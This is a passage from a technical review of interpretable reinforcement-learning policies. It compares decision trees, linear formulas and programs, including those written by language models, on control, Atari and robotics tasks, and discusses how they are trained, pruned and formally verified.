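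They then rewrote the policies as plain Python programs that do one operation at a time, a step they call unfolding. In the folded version of the MountainCar formula, a single line calls a function named "predict", which hides the arithmetic. The unfolded version has one line for each of the formula's three weighted sums, which score pushing left, coasting and pushing right. The program then compares the first two scores, compares the higher of them with the third, and performs the action with the highest score. A reader can see all six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and two comparisons.

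Each unfolded program gets two scores, matching Lipton's two senses of simulatability. Time per decision stands for the effort of working out one action, and size in bytes stands for the effort of reading the whole policy. Unfolding was necessary because without it, policies of the same class got almost identical scores even when one had many times more parameters than another.

Trees were more interpretable than networks when measured by decision time, but a network could beat a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. Kohler and colleagues take this as support for their method, since earlier user studies had favoured trees and Lipton had argued that compact networks can be easier to understand as a whole. The support is modest, because Lipton's claim was an argument rather than a measurement and nobody read any of the 40,000 policies.

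The small policies almost always matched their experts on classic control, but on average they did not on MuJoCo and Atari. No class of policy was best on every task. A tree gave the best trade-off on Pong by either score, and a small network gave the best on LunarLander. On LunarLander, the policy could be made simpler up to a point without losing performance, and on Pong only the simpler policies solved the game. No policy solved Seaquest, whose object list has 180 numbers in this study, compared with 20 for Pong.

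"Solved" means passing a fixed threshold, which may be well below the expert's return. For the simulated robot HalfCheetah, the threshold was 3,000, and some fairly simple policies passed it. Ringer and Tokic used a ready-made HalfCheetah network from the same software project, which averaged 8,898. Their tree with up to 1,024 leaves averaged 5,023, so it would count as solving the task with 56% of the network's return.

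Kohler and colleagues also asked which properties of a task predict how interpretable its policies will be. The number of state dimensions, or inputs, accounted for 81% of the total importance in predicting decision time and 36% in predicting policy size. This is partly because a linear formula needs one more multiplication per action for each added input. With only 16 tasks, it is also hard to separate the effect of the number of inputs from that of other things that make a task difficult, such as the number of actions, which is 18 in Seaquest and six in Pong.

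They also compared their scores with verification time, but only for networks. For each task, they generated 500 random questions asking whether the policy could ever choose certain actions in a certain range of states. A useful question of this kind would be whether a lander close to the ground could ever push itself downwards. When the answer was no, verification time rose exponentially as the networks became slower or larger. This suggests that the three measures agree for networks, but doesn't show whether they agree for trees.

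The study's biggest weakness is that it had no human readers. A computer multiplies two decimals about as quickly as it compares them, but a person takes much longer, so decision time probably makes formulas and networks look more interpretable than they are. Size in bytes can also mislead, since replacing "s[0]" with "car_position" would make a program easier to read but worsen its score. The returns may understate what small policies can do, because all of them learned by imitating ready-made experts and might do better with strategies of their own. None of them solves Seaquest, and the cause could be feature loss, form loss or search loss.

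### Reading a trade-off curve

Researchers usually plot these results as a graph with complexity on the horizontal axis, return on the vertical axis, and one point per policy. A policy is on the frontier if no other policy on the graph is simpler without having a lower return, or has a higher return without being more complex. Simplifying loses no return where the frontier is flat, but even a little simplifying loses a lot where it is steep.

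Ringer and Tokic traced such curves by pruning. They started with large trees and removed branches that the policy rarely visited, running the policy again each time to check that its return had not fallen too far. On most tasks the return declined gradually and then collapsed. Here are some of the trees they obtained for a version of LunarLander with continuous engine thrust, where 200 counts as solved and the original network scored about 262:

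| Leaves | Average return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 |
| 121 | 136.8 ± 157.8 |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 |

The 121-leaf tree loses about half the return, while the 32-leaf tree, about a quarter of the size, loses about a fifth. Adding tests that change nothing would turn the 32-leaf tree into a 121-leaf tree that makes exactly the same moves, so the best possible return cannot fall as the size limit rises. The dip in the middle must come from search loss, chance, or both, and judging by the 121-leaf tree alone would overstate how much return a readable policy has to give up.

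A low point on the graph thus shows only that one method failed to find a good policy of that size. A high point is more informative because it shows that such a policy exists for that task. But the best of many noisy averages is probably partly due to luck, so Kohler and colleagues ran their selected policies again on 100 new episodes. A point can also move when interpretability is measured differently, since a large tree may be quick to use but slow to read.

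A policy that agrees with the expert more often can still earn a lower return, so agreement cannot replace return as the measure of performance. In one of Qian and colleagues' LunarLander experiments, a tree chose the same action as the expert network in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of the network's return. A linear formula agreed with the network in 73% of states and earned 198.4% of its return.

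## How are decision-tree policies trained, and where do they lose performance?

Most methods for training a decision-tree policy use distillation, which requires a trained neural network. They don't train the tree directly because the usual procedure for training networks doesn't work on trees. That procedure adjusts each weight based on how a slight change to it would change the network's output. Moving a threshold in a tree from 5 to 5.1 usually changes no decisions, and occasionally flips one to a different action.

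### Copying an expert

The simplest kind of distillation is behaviour cloning. Researchers run the expert network for many episodes, record each state and the action the expert chose, and fit a tree to this data with an ordinary method such as CART. The data contains only states the expert reached, so one wrong move can take the tree to a state unlike any it was trained on, where it is likely to make more wrong moves.

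Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, give the standard limit on how much performance a tree can lose when it imitates an expert. Suppose an episode lasts T steps, the tree can lose at most 1 per step, and it disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. The tree may then lose up to T²ε per episode, because it departs from the expert's path about Tε times on average and each departure can affect up to T steps. If T is 200 and ε is 0.1%, the tree can lose up to 40. If each mistake affected only the step where it happened, the limit would be 0.2.

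DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), also records the states the student reaches:

1. Run the expert, record its states and actions, and fit a first tree.
2. Run the current tree and record the states it reaches.
3. Look up what the expert would do in each of those states, and add the answers to the record.
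4. Fit a new tree to the whole record and go back to step 2.

*Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) summarises the general version, in which the expert chooses a fraction β of the actions in step 2 and the student chooses the rest. The original tests included steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart and playing Super Mario Bros.

DAgger needs an expert that can supply an action for any state, so it can learn from a neural network but not from a fixed log of past decisions. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) addresses this limitation with a method that learns from a fixed log and concentrates on the states where the choice of action matters most. Its motivating case is financial trading, where the choice between buying and not buying usually makes little difference but matters a great deal when the price jumps.

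### Weighting the mistakes that matter

VIPER, the algorithm Bastani and colleagues used to train their Pong trees, adds a similar idea to DAgger. When the ball is on the far side of the screen, a wrong move costs nothing because the paddle has time to recover. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, a wrong move costs a point. VIPER gives each state s a weight:

```
w(s) = V*(s) − min over a of Q*(s, a)
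```

Q*(s, a) is the return if the agent takes action a in state s and the expert makes every later decision. V*(s) is the return if the expert makes this decision too. The weight is therefore the largest loss of return that a single wrong action could cause. Before fitting each tree, VIPER draws a new training set from the record, choosing states with probability proportional to their weights. If the record has 990 states of weight 0.01 and ten of weight 1, the ten high-weight states make up 1% of the record but, on average, about half of the training set.

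For Pong, the expert was a network that played from pixels, while the tree received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of ten games each and compared the smallest trees that reached a given score:

| Pong score | VIPER, nodes | DAgger, nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER and DAgger used the same inputs and the same kind of tree, so the difference in their results comes from the search. If people could accept at most 1,000 nodes, DAgger's failure to play perfectly would be search loss, because VIPER found a tree within that limit that plays perfectly. A perfect score takes six times as many nodes as a score of 20, which is one point lower.

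On cart-pole, a tree with a single test earned the maximum of 200. Fitted Q iteration, an older method that trains a tree without an expert, reached only 104.3 after 200,000 practice episodes. But VIPER's advantage over DAgger may be limited to larger trees. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) found that a simplified version of DAgger did about as well as VIPER when the trees had to be small.

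### Why the best imitator may not be the best tree

When a tree is too small to copy the expert completely, its reward depends on which of the expert's decisions it copies. Bastani and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor. The expert walks left and, just before the end, turns down to collect a reward of T. The left end of the corridor gives no reward, and the right end gives T − α, where α is between 0 and 1. If the tree can only repeat one action, always going right earns nearly the full reward despite disagreeing with the expert at almost every step, while always going left earns nothing even though it agrees with the expert everywhere except at the turn.

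Bastani and colleagues prove that an exact measure of lost return ranks "always right" higher. VIPER's weights only approximate that measure, because they assume the worst possible mistake. In every cell where the expert walks left, turning down ends the episode with nothing. All those cells therefore get the same weight as the turn, and the weighting doesn't help. Li and colleagues instead score each action by the return it loses. In most cells, going right loses nothing because the expert could still walk back in time, but going left at the turn loses everything. Their method would therefore favour "always right". They also add a penalty for disagreeing with the expert, since a small tree trained only on these losses can drift into states that the record doesn't cover.

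The way an expert breaks ties between equally good actions can also hurt imitation. In the four-cell grid of Kohler and colleagues, a tree with one test is optimal, and every action in the goal cell earns the same reward. When the expert broke ties by taking the first action on its list, it usually went left in the goal cell and so used three different actions across the grid. A tree with one test has only two leaves, so it could not copy those three actions. Imitation found the best tree much more reliably when the expert broke ties at random.

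### Training the tree directly

Using reinforcement learning to improve the tree's own return would avoid these problems. SYMPOL, the method of Marton and colleagues, does this with gradients. It starts with a complete tree of depth 7 and, for each test, stores a score and a threshold for every feature. When the tree chooses an action, each test uses only the highest-scoring feature and rounds the result to yes or no, so the policy is always an ordinary decision tree. When SYMPOL calculates how to adjust the numbers, it ignores the rounding, which gives it a usable direction for each adjustment.

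Changing a tree's first test can send almost every state down a different path, which makes training unstable. SYMPOL therefore gathers more experience between updates as training goes on. It also uses a neural network to estimate returns during training, but this doesn't make the policy harder to read because the trained tree chooses actions without the network.

Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with trees distilled from a neural network. Each figure below averages 25 episodes, five from each of five training runs, and higher is better. In Acrobot, a two-part arm has to swing upwards. In Pendulum, the policy must swing a rod up and keep it upright.

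| Task | SYMPOL tree | Distilled tree, depth 5 | Distilled tree, depth 8 | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −197 | −150 | 241 |
| MountainCar (continuous) | 94 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −191 |

The Pendulum scores make it unusually easy to separate search loss from form loss. A depth limit of 8 also allows any tree of depth 7, so a depth-8 tree could have scored at least −323. The distilled tree scored −854, so at least 531 points of its shortfall are search loss, allowing for noise in the averages. SYMPOL's trees were also fairly small, averaging about 50 nodes after removal of tests that could not affect the outcome, compared with 292 for the distilled trees of depth 8.

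On LunarLander, SYMPOL scored almost 300 points less than the network. A good tree seems possible on this task, since Ringer and Tokic distilled one with at most 1,024 leaves that scored 233, and the 32-leaf tree described earlier did well on the version with continuous thrust. SYMPOL's trees can have up to 128 leaves, so much of its shortfall is probably search loss. Some could be form loss, because Marton and colleagues say the distillation method Ringer and Tokic adopted allows tests that combine several features.

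Trees did better in grid worlds, where the inputs are categories such as "lava" or "wall". In one world with a gap in a wall of lava, SYMPOL averaged 0.953 and the network 0.760. The network could have represented an equally good policy, so its search loss was larger than the tree's total loss.

Marton and colleagues also inspected one of their trees, which had solved a grid world where the goal was always in the same corner. The tests at its nodes showed that it followed the wall and avoided lava rather than looking for the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They retrained it with random positions, and the new tree recognised the goal and reached it.

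### Turning questions into actions

In *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) kept a neural network during training but changed the task so that any policy the network learned would be a tree. The policy's input is a lower and an upper bound on each feature, rather than the state itself. These bounds start as wide as possible. At each step, the agent can either take an ordinary action or test whether a feature is above some value. A test tightens one bound and incurs a small penalty, but leaves the state of the world unchanged. After an ordinary action, the bounds reset to their widest values.

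In the four-cell grid, both coordinates run from 0 to 2. The agent starts with only these bounds and tests whether x is at most 1. If it is, the agent narrows the range of x to between 0 and 1 and moves right, and then it has to test again.

Extracting the tree starts with looking up the policy's choice at the widest bounds. If the choice is a question, it becomes a test in the tree, and the procedure repeats for the bounds that follow from each answer. If it is an ordinary action, it becomes a leaf. The resulting tree is exactly the policy the network learned, so the conversion loses no performance. A larger penalty for questions makes training favour short trees more strongly.

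Kohler and colleagues showed that this is a problem of acting with hidden information. The policy must choose from the current bounds alone, without memory or randomness. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard in general, even with full knowledge of the task's rules.

Ordinary learning struggles in this grid. When an agent can see the state, one policy is best in every state, so training can improve each state's choice separately. Here, the agent has the same observation, "nothing known yet", in all four cells. In the top-right cell, the best choice is to go down immediately, but an agent that always goes down from the left column never reaches the goal. The estimated value of an action is also an average over the cells where the agent might be, weighted by how often it is in each. Those weights depend on the policy, so improving one choice changes the estimates for the others.

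To test how much this matters, Kohler and colleagues gave the agent a small reward of 0.5 for each question, because questions delay the reward at the goal. By their formulas, with γ at 0.99, the one-test tree is then worth about 74, compared with about 50 for always moving right or for asking questions forever. Across many training settings, Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action, found the one-test tree in only 3% of runs, and all of this loss is search loss. When the agent could see which cell it was in, Q-learning found the best policy in 50% of runs, whether or not the agent could also ask questions, so the obstacle was the hidden state rather than the extra actions.

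They also tried to reproduce Topin and colleagues' results on CartPole, with a maximum score of 200 and trees at most two tests deep. Topin and colleagues had found direct training about as good as imitation. In the new runs, the best configuration of direct training averaged 139, while a typical imitated tree scored 185. Some direct runs produced good trees, with scores up to about 175, but the most common results were trees that repeated one action and policies that repeated the same test forever. Topin and colleagues had not explained how they limited depth, so the two sets of experiments may differ in important ways.

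Direct training succeeded when the task was plain classification. *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same construction for classification, with a new random example after each answer. The agent's answer doesn't affect which example comes next, so the policy no longer changes the mixture of cases behind each set of bounds. Kohler and colleagues found that reinforcement learning then consistently learned the best tree. For other tasks, they recommend imitation or methods like SYMPOL, which fix the tree's layout in advance and let the tree test the true state.

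### Pruning a tree that is too large

Another option is to train a large tree and then prune it. Ringer and Tokic compared three ways of doing this. Two use only the tree and its training data. One of these limits the depth, and the other stops splitting once most of the examples at a node have the same action. The third method, which produced the LunarLander trees described earlier, removes the nodes that the policy visits least.

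A rarely visited node can still be crucial, for the same reason that VIPER weights states unequally. Ringer and Tokic therefore reject a cut if the return falls too far in one step or drops below a fixed minimum. To save time, they remove nodes in batches, and when a batch fails, they split it in half and try each half. They also merge neighbouring leaves with the same action, which shrinks the tree without changing its behaviour.

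This third method did best on most tasks. On CartPole, its last step reduced a tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance. On Acrobot, pruning sometimes raised the return, perhaps because the removed branches had fitted noise in the training data. But pruning cannot easily restore performance lost in distillation. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the network averaged 3,917 and the tree with up to 1,024 leaves averaged 1,815 before any pruning.

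### Proving what a tree will do

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that a policy with a good average return can still fail in rare cases. Trees are easier to check for such failures than neural networks because each leaf assigns one action to a simple region of states.

Bastani and colleagues used this to check a 31-node tree that had earned the maximum score in test games of their simplified Pong. Within each region, the next positions of the ball and paddle are linear functions of the current ones, so linear equations and inequalities can describe every possible game up to a fixed number of steps. They wanted to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies after each return, so the policy never loses.

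They then used Z3, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, to look for a starting state for which the claim was false. It found one with the ball near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues located the bad decision in the tree and added one test at the top to override it. Lengthening the paddle slightly also solved the problem. After either repair, Z3 found no counterexample, which proves that the policy never loses this game. Each check took less than five seconds. The original network did not fail from that starting state, but they could not tell whether it failed from others.

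In Atari Pong, checking the effect of small changes to an observation took under 3 seconds for the tree but much longer for a separately trained network. Reluplex, a tool for verifying networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the five states tested and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses failed safety proofs to improve a decision-tree policy. Its verifier starts with a box containing every possible starting state. The tree's thresholds cut the box into pieces, each with one action, and the verifier calculates where each piece goes next. It repeats this process and checks whether any piece leaves the safe region. The calculated pieces can be slightly too large, so a "safe" verdict is a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm. When a check fails, VESPA traces the failure back to earlier states and starts half of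 the next training episodes from those states.

On CartPole, this raised the average number of steps that the verifier could prove safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, out of a target of 200. Two rounds of training with the counterexamples achieved as much as ten without them. On continuous MountainCar, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the goal from every starting position. Return was a poor guide to safety, since none of the CartPole policies with nearly perfect returns had a proof covering all 200 steps, and for one of them the proof covered only 27.

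### Trees that only a computer can check

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) applied distillation and verification to teams of simulated drones. The drones move on a 20-by-20 grid, send each other one of 128 messages, and try to capture three targets. Each drone's tree has a depth of 15 and about 1,800 tests, so a team of five has about 9,000 tests.

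The trees agreed with the networks on 97.9% of decisions. Most of the improvement over a simpler attempt came from adding input features. Trees of the same depth agreed on only 78.2% of decisions when given the raw observations. Adding distances and other spatial features raised agreement to 89.4%, and features describing messages and the task accounted for the rest of the increase.

Farooq and Iqbal then used PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in a system, to check 18 requirements for teams of five. The policies met 16, including all five safety requirements. The estimated chance of a collision was 0.3% per episode, against a limit of 1%. In one of the two failures, the drones captured all three targets in 43.8% of episodes, short of the required 50%.

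These results are weaker than the proof for simplified Pong. PRISM checks a model of the trees that uses estimates of how neighbouring drones behave, and the networks disagree with the trees on about 2% of decisions. The worst-case bound on how much those disagreements could raise the probability of a collision over 200 steps is 4.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran the networks for 10,000 episodes, and collisions occurred in 0.2% of them. For seven drones, they calculate that errors in the estimates could raise a collision risk of 0.41% by up to 1.68 percentage points. The total could then reach about 2.1%, although they write that it would stay well below 1%.

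Checking five drones took 52 minutes, and checking seven took nearly four hours. A person could follow any one decision in at most 15 tests but could hardly read a whole tree. Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting, for human auditors, the branches that lead to likely collisions, which form subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes.

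## Can policies written as programs match neural networks?

A decision tree may need many tests to approximate something as simple as holding a steady speed. A program may express the same behaviour in a few lines, because it can do arithmetic, remember earlier observations and repeat steps. Good programs are hard to find, however, because there are so many candidates and a small edit can make a good policy useless. Earlier researchers used a neural network to guide the search for programs in a small language designed for the task. More recently, researchers have had language models write the programs.

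### Searching a small language

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) learned programs that drive a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. The policy receives 29 sensor readings and controls the steering and accelerator. A grammar, a set of rules for building programs, limits the search to programs that switch between PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard engineering device that keeps a quantity near a target. It adds three terms, based on the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change.

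Their search found this program for the accelerator, shown here in plainer notation:

```
if -0.001 < track_position < 0.001:  target = 0.44
else:                                target = 0.40

accelerate =  3.97 * (target - rpm_now)
           +  0.01 * (sum of target - rpm, last five readings)
           + 48.79 * (rpm_before - rpm_now)
```

The program aims for a slightly higher engine speed when the car is almost exactly on the centre line. Suppose the car is there and the engine speed has held at 0.42. The three terms are 0.079, 0.001 and 0, so the car accelerates gently. If the engine speed has just risen from 0.41 to 0.42, the last term is −0.488 and the total is about −0.41, so the car eases off. The program uses only two of the 29 sensors. People who already expected PID control to work supplied much of its structure.

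The search runs as follows:

1. Train a neural network to drive by ordinary reinforcement learning, and record its actions.
2. List short programs that the grammar allows, with the numbers left blank. Fill in the numbers so that each program imitates the network, and keep the program that earns the most reward.
3. Drive with the current program, and record what the network would do in the situations that arise.
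4. Try programs with a similar structure and keep the closest imitator. Go back to step 3 until the reward stops improving.

Steps 3 and 4 resemble DAgger. The search needs the network because reward changes erratically from one program to the next, so reward alone is a poor guide.

The network may drive in a way that no allowed program can copy. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with PROPEL, which trains the network to improve on the current program without straying far from it. The combined policy is π(s) + λf(s), where π is the program, f is a network and λ is a small number. In each round, PROPEL holds π fixed, trains f to improve the combined policy, and then searches for a new program that imitates it.

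They also prove that, after T rounds, the programs fall short of the best one in the language by an average of at most on the order of σ√(1/T + ε) + β, where ε measures imperfect imitation, and σ and β measure noise and bias in training. Errors in imitation therefore don't accumulate from round to round. The proof makes the strong assumption, for a racing car, that cost is a convex function of the policy, which roughly means that there are no dead ends where every small change makes things worse.

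Each method had 25 training runs per track. The table gives the median of the best lap times in seconds, and "crash" means that more than half the runs failed to complete a lap.

| Track | Hand-written controller | Neural network | 2018 program search | PROPEL program | PROPEL tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 313 | 79 | 108 | 94 | 78 |
| E-Road | 323 | 90 | 127 | 119 | 79 |
| Aalborg | 244 | 101 | 163 | 147 | 110 |
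| Ruudskogen | 340 | crash | crash | 125 | 119 |
| Alpine-2 | 403 | crash | crash | 257 | 236 |

The language used with PROPEL is a simplified version of the 2018 language, so the older search's laps were probably slower because it failed to find better programs that its language allowed. The tree had the same sensors as the program and the same kind of training, and it was faster on every track. So the roughly 15 seconds the program lost on G-Track were due to its small language or the search within it, not its sensors.

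The results on the two hardest tracks are weaker evidence for programs than they appear. PROPEL started from the hand-written controller, which is slow but never crashes, while the network it was compared with did not. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from a trained network instead, it also failed on several tracks.

### Driving on new tracks

The strongest argument for these programs was that they also worked on tracks they had not trained on. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) compares the 2018 lap times with its own new results. The two networks in the table differ only in their reward.

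| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crash | 1:48 (10 of 13 finish) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crash | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crash | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crash | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

With the original reward, the networks are faster on the training tracks but crash on all four new ones, while the programs finish every track. PROPEL's results follow the same pattern, though its programs are less reliable. Verma and colleagues trained policies on each of five tracks and tested them on the other four. Most of the programs finished in 10 of the 20 pairings of training and test tracks, while most of the networks finished in two. Eight of the networks' failures are weak evidence about transfer, because most of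 the networks trained on Ruudskogen or Alpine-2 had not learned to finish the track they were trained on.

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs transferred because they drove slowly. At each moment, the reward is

```
β · V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V |d|
```

where V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track and d is its distance from the centre line. The original experiments used β = 1, and the cautious reward uses β = 0.5. If the car points straight along the track, the formula reduces to V(β − |d|). With the original reward, driving faster pays whenever the car is within 1 unit of the centre line. With the cautious reward, it pays only within half a unit.

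That change was enough for most of the networks that learned a training track to finish the new ones too. On Aalborg and its two test tracks, the cautious networks were also faster than the program. But only 13 of 30 networks learned the training track G-Track-1, and only four of 15 learned Aalborg, whereas all three runs of the program search produced a program that finished the new tracks. Developers can discard networks that fail on their training track, so the low success rate mainly increases the amount of training needed. But three of the 13 networks that learned G-Track-1 still failed on G-Track-2.

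PROPEL's trees also fit the speed explanation, because they are faster than its programs and transfer less well, though still better than the networks. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that if the search found faster programs, those programs would not transfer. If they are right, the program is seven seconds slower on G-Track-1 for the same reason that it succeeds on other tracks.

### Giving the network the program's inputs

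Karel is a simulated robot that moves around a grid, picking up and putting down markers. Its programs can test whether the way ahead, to the left or to the right is clear, and whether there is a marker in the robot's cell. An earlier system called LEAPS represents programs as lists of numbers, with similar lists for programs that behave similarly. It searches these lists for a program with a high return. The programs it found also worked on much larger grids than those used in training, while neural networks did not.

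However, some of those networks received the whole grid as input. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network only the facts that the programs could test, plus the robot's last action. On a staircase, the surroundings can look the same going up and going down, so the last action shows which way the robot is moving. The table gives the average return on the small training grids, followed by the return on 100-by-100 grids. The maximum return is 1.

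| Task | LEAPS program | Network, whole grid | Network, program's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00, then 1.00 | 1.00, then 0.00 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00, then 1.00 | 1.00, then 0.00 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81, then 0.21 | 0.32, then 0.01 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45, then 0.45 | 0.29, then 0.00 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45, then 0.00 | 0.90, then 0.00 | 0.59, then 0.04 |

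On these tasks, the choice of features explains the difference in transfer much better than the form of the policy does. A network that sees the whole grid can rely on absolute positions, which work on an 8-by-8 grid but not on a larger one. No policy, whatever its form, can do this if its inputs describe only the robot's surroundings. Readable features can therefore help a network transfer even when nobody needs to interpret it.

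The inputs are only part of the explanation. A more complex recurrent network, which has its own memory, did badly with the program's inputs and often failed even on the small grids. Leaving information out can also lower performance. On Harvester's small grid, the network with all the inputs scored 0.90 and the one with fewer inputs scored 0.59. The missing inputs could explain some of that gap.

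The successful network's policy could also be written in a readable form, because the network has so few inputs. Four yes/no facts and five possible last actions give 80 combinations, so an 80-row table could describe the whole policy.

Programs kept some advantage in a parking task, where a car must leave a space between two others. The programs were state machines, which switch between a few fixed actions. One of them drives forward and left until the car in front is too close, then back and right, and repeats this until the way is clear. Rajabpour and colleagues trained both kinds of policy on gaps of 12 to 13.5 units and tested them on gaps of 11 to 12. The state machines' success rate fell from 26% to 16%, and the networks' fell from 86% to 18%. Two of the 30 state machines solved all 100 test cases and none of the 15 networks did, but a typical policy of either kind was unreliable.

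One proposal is to test programs on tasks that need a structure networks struggle to learn, such as a queue. In a maze with few walls, a program written by a language model reached the goal every time on grids of 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 cells. A recurrent network scored about 0.1 on average on both. The program used breadth-first search, which keeps a queue of cells to explore, but this method assumes the agent can jump between distant cells. The result also comes from a single run, so it is more useful as an example of what programs can do than as a measure of their advantage over networks.

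### Having a language model write the program

A language model can propose a whole program at once and already contains much knowledge about games and control. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, wrote Python policies for six Atari games. Its inputs were lists of objects with their velocities, and its instructions did not include the rules of the games or any examples of play. After each game, the model received the score and a record of the game, then rewrote the program. Each run lasted 20 games.

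One Pong program scored −8 by steering the paddle towards the ball's current height. The paddle kept arriving late, so the model revised the program to aim for where the ball was going:

```
target = ball_y + 5 * ball_speed_y

if paddle_y < target - 4:    move down
elif paddle_y > target + 4:  move up
else:                        stay
```

Suppose the ball is at height 100 and moving down by 3 pixels per step, and the paddle is at 106. The old program holds still because the paddle is within 8 pixels of the ball. The new one aims for 115 and moves the paddle down. It scored 18 in the next game, and it is almost the same as the three-line tree in the opening section, with the ball's velocity added. VIPER needed a 127-node tree to score 20 from a similar description of the game, so simple arithmetic can replace many of a tree's tests.

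Ahmed and colleagues compared the programs with PPO, a widely used method for training neural networks by reinforcement learning. The programs scored higher on all six games when PPO had 100,000 training steps. After 20 million steps, PPO led on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, but the programs still led on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. The programs needed fewer than 60,000 steps on most games.

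The comparison is less even than those counts suggest. The programs are given an object list with positions and velocities, which a learner working from pixels has to discover for itself. Each program's score is the median over three runs of the best single game in each run, so it probably includes some luck. Revisions often made things worse, and 72% of the games scored below the best earlier game in the same run, so it was essential to keep the best program.

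Ahmed and colleagues used Flappy Bird to test whether the programs could cope with changes to the game. Three programs trained on the normal game survived to the 20,000-step limit under stronger gravity, added drag, a mid-game increase in gravity and a narrower gap between the pipes. When a change defeated a program, they kept its structure and adjusted only its numbers, which restored full survival in three of five cases. Reversed gravity would need a different program, because flapping would push the bird the wrong way. They did not test networks under these changes, so the results do not show that a network would have done worse.

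### Readable features with fitted weights

For simulated robots, the policy has to output precise forces, and a language model has little basis for guessing the right numbers. Ahmed and colleagues therefore split the job. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote a list of features, and a numerical search found how much weight to give each one. The policy is

```
forces = W · φ(observation, time)
```

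with each force limited to the allowed range. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot that runs in a plane, φ contains 14 features, including the body's tilt, its forward speed, the combined angle of the back-leg joints and a wave that rises and falls with time. The robot has six motors, so W has 84 weights. The search repeatedly makes random changes to the weights and moves them in directions that raise the return. The language model never sees the weights, and the search never changes the features.

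The fitted policy puts most of its weight on the robot's current posture and motion and less on the timing waves, so it mainly reacts to what the body is doing. A person can understand each of the 14 inputs, but each motor's force depends on all 14 at once, which makes the policy harder to follow than the Pong program.

Ahmed and colleagues' policy for the HalfCheetah robot earned a return of 3,959 and covered 213 metres in 1,000 steps. That return would meet Kohler and colleagues' threshold for solving the task, but it is only 44% of the average for Ringer and Tokic's neural network, which may have been tested on a different version of the simulator. Ahmed and colleagues did not train an online neural network for these tasks. On nine of ten robots, their policies beat two systems that write a model of the world and plan with it, but those systems were sometimes very weak. Both had negative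 returns on HalfCheetah, for example.

Return can also be misleading here, because several of the robots earn reward just for staying upright. The humanoid policy had a return of 473 but typically drifted 0.44 metres backwards. The Walker2d policy had a return of 1,389 but moved only about 3 metres in 1,000 steps.

It is also unclear how much the language model's features helped. Ahmed and colleagues note that earlier work found the same kind of random search competitive with reinforcement learning when fitting plain linear policies. A test with the raw joint angles and velocities as inputs would show how much return the new features added.

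### Reading the environment's source code

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, gave the program writer much more information. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6 Astra, and let it read each environment's source code, which specifies how actions change the world and what earns reward. The agent could also test its programs for up to 1,600 episodes per task. The researchers told it not to train models. The finished programs received the same observations as the networks and could not consult the source code or the language model while running.

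The programs beat model-free networks on 15 of 16 online tasks, in which a learner can practise in the environment. Model-free networks don't build a model that predicts what their actions will do. The table shows some of the tasks, including the one where the programs lost. The StarCraft and FourRooms figures are percentages of games won or completed, and the others are returns.

| Task | Model-free network | Program, no source code | Program, with source code |
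|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, mixed units | 6 | 93 | 100 |
| StarCraft, 8 marines against 9 | 95 | 79 | 85 |
| FourRooms (finding a goal) | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander with wind | 148 | 281 | 278 |
| BipedalWalker | 209 | 236 | 296 |
| BipedalWalker Hardcore | −96 | −28 | −13 |

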